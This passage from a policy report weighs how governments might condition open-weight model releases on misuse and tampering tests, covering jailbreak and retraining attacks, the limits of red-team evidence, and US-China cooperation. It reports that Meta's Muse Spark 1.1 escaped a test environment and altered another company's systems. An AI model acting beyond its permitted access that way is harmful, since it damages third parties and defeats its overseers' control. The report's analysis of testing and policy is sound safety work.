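Hedlin's payment, the Manhattan Institute's schedule and tiered release all require somebody to decide that a model is safe enough before its weights are public, so all three depend on tests that can support that decision. The Genesis initiative may not require such a decision, since nobody has announced a misuse test for GS1.

Existing tests are much better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. The government teams' routine tests mostly leave out tampering, and every model that Hossain and colleagues attacked failed at least once. TAR was the only extra defence that clearly reduced the harm in those attacks, and *Beyond the Binary* calls it promising but early-stage. But the model also lost so much general knowledge under TAR that a lab using it might meet Hedlin's safety criteria and fail the performance criteria.

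Even a perfect result leaves a lot of doubt. If a tester tries n attacks, chosen at random from all those an attacker might use, and none works, then with 95 percent confidence the share that would work is below roughly

3 / n

After 300 failed attacks, the share of attacks that succeed could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, an attacker making another 300 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Real attackers also copy what worked for others rather than choosing at random, and they can use methods invented after the tester signed the certificate.

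Testers can support narrower claims, such as that a model lacks a dangerous ability even after a determined effort to draw it out. That evidence is convincing for weak models, but Hedlin's commitment covers frontier models, and hacking ability is hard to separate from the programming ability customers want. Testers can also show that a model's marginal risk is low, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss, although that standard loosens with every release.

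Releasing older models, as the Manhattan Institute's plan might encourage, would give testers more time. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* notes that risks behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while a frontier model may have unfamiliar ones. A year of experience with a closed model would reveal many of its abilities, but less about what people could do after retraining it, because the developer would have controlled the weights.

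A government could start now by paying for specific safeguards rather than for a verdict that a model is "safe". For instance, it could require a developer to filter dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, let an independent team attack the model for a fixed number of GPU-hours, and publish a summary of the results. O'Brien and colleagues' study provides some evidence that such a filter is worth having, though only for a small model. An inspector could check that the developer had met these requirements, but meeting them would not guarantee that the model was harmless.

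### Small developers and foreign models

Safety conditions can favour large companies. Repeating OpenAI's tampering tests of gpt-oss would be a minor expense for a developer spending $2 billion on a model but impossible for many university laboratories. Payment on delivery is also a difficulty, because the lab in the example has to find $2.2 billion before it receives anything. Hedlin expects the commitment to attract private investors, but that would help a company with a good record more than an unknown one. The government could reduce the problem by testing small developers' models for free and paying part of the prize at earlier stages.

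Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) objects that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed American systems and cede open ones to other countries. This is a fair objection to a compulsory licence, but it is weaker against Hedlin's plan because a lab that ignores the criteria loses only a payment. Tiered release falls in between, since a developer would have to withhold some models it might otherwise have published.

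Conditions on American developers also do not stop a foreign company from publishing a dangerous model. Hedlin proposes that the United States respond by competing with safer open-weight models instead of leaving the field to China. American labs could share new safeguards with Chinese ones, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. If both countries had leading open-weight models, they would make comparable promises in any agreement, and China would have less reason to see an American safety proposal as an attack on its industry.

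This is a reasonable case for developing and sharing better safeguards, but a weaker one for expecting American releases to reduce deliberate misuse, because a criminal can choose the most helpful model available, whatever its origin. The Manhattan Institute paper cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. An American model's resistance to hijacking would benefit its ordinary users, but its resistance to jailbreaks would do little to stop an attacker who could retrain it.

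Chinese releases may not continue at the same pace. In *China's AI Has Winning Formula, America Don't Panic*, Hsu describes reports that Chinese officials had discussed restricting overseas access to some of the country's most advanced models. Hsu, too, wants the United States and its allies to release open-weight models on a dependable schedule.

The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) proposes a working group of American and Chinese specialists who would meet regularly to compare concerns and good practice on open-weight models. Both countries can inspect published weights, so neither would have to rely on the other's claims about them. The article warns that each side may be tempted to use safety standards to harm the other's companies.

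### What governments have adopted

The Genesis initiative is the only government programme among the four designs, and the only one without an announced misuse test. Hedlin's commitment and the Manhattan Institute's trade are still proposals. Some developers release models in stages, but they decide for themselves when a model is ready.

The US government's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly exempts American open-weight models, contrary to NTIA's 2024 advice. As of August 2026, the White House had no plans to publish the review framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). A developer can therefore face less scrutiny by releasing a model's weights openly, even though it cannot reverse that release.

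MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing firm had misconfigured the environment. The model altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this plan should not exempt the new model from the tests the old one would face.

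Dille reported on 2 December 2026 that the Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, had asked Congress to protect access to open-weight AI models, partly because they lower the cost of using AI (*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).
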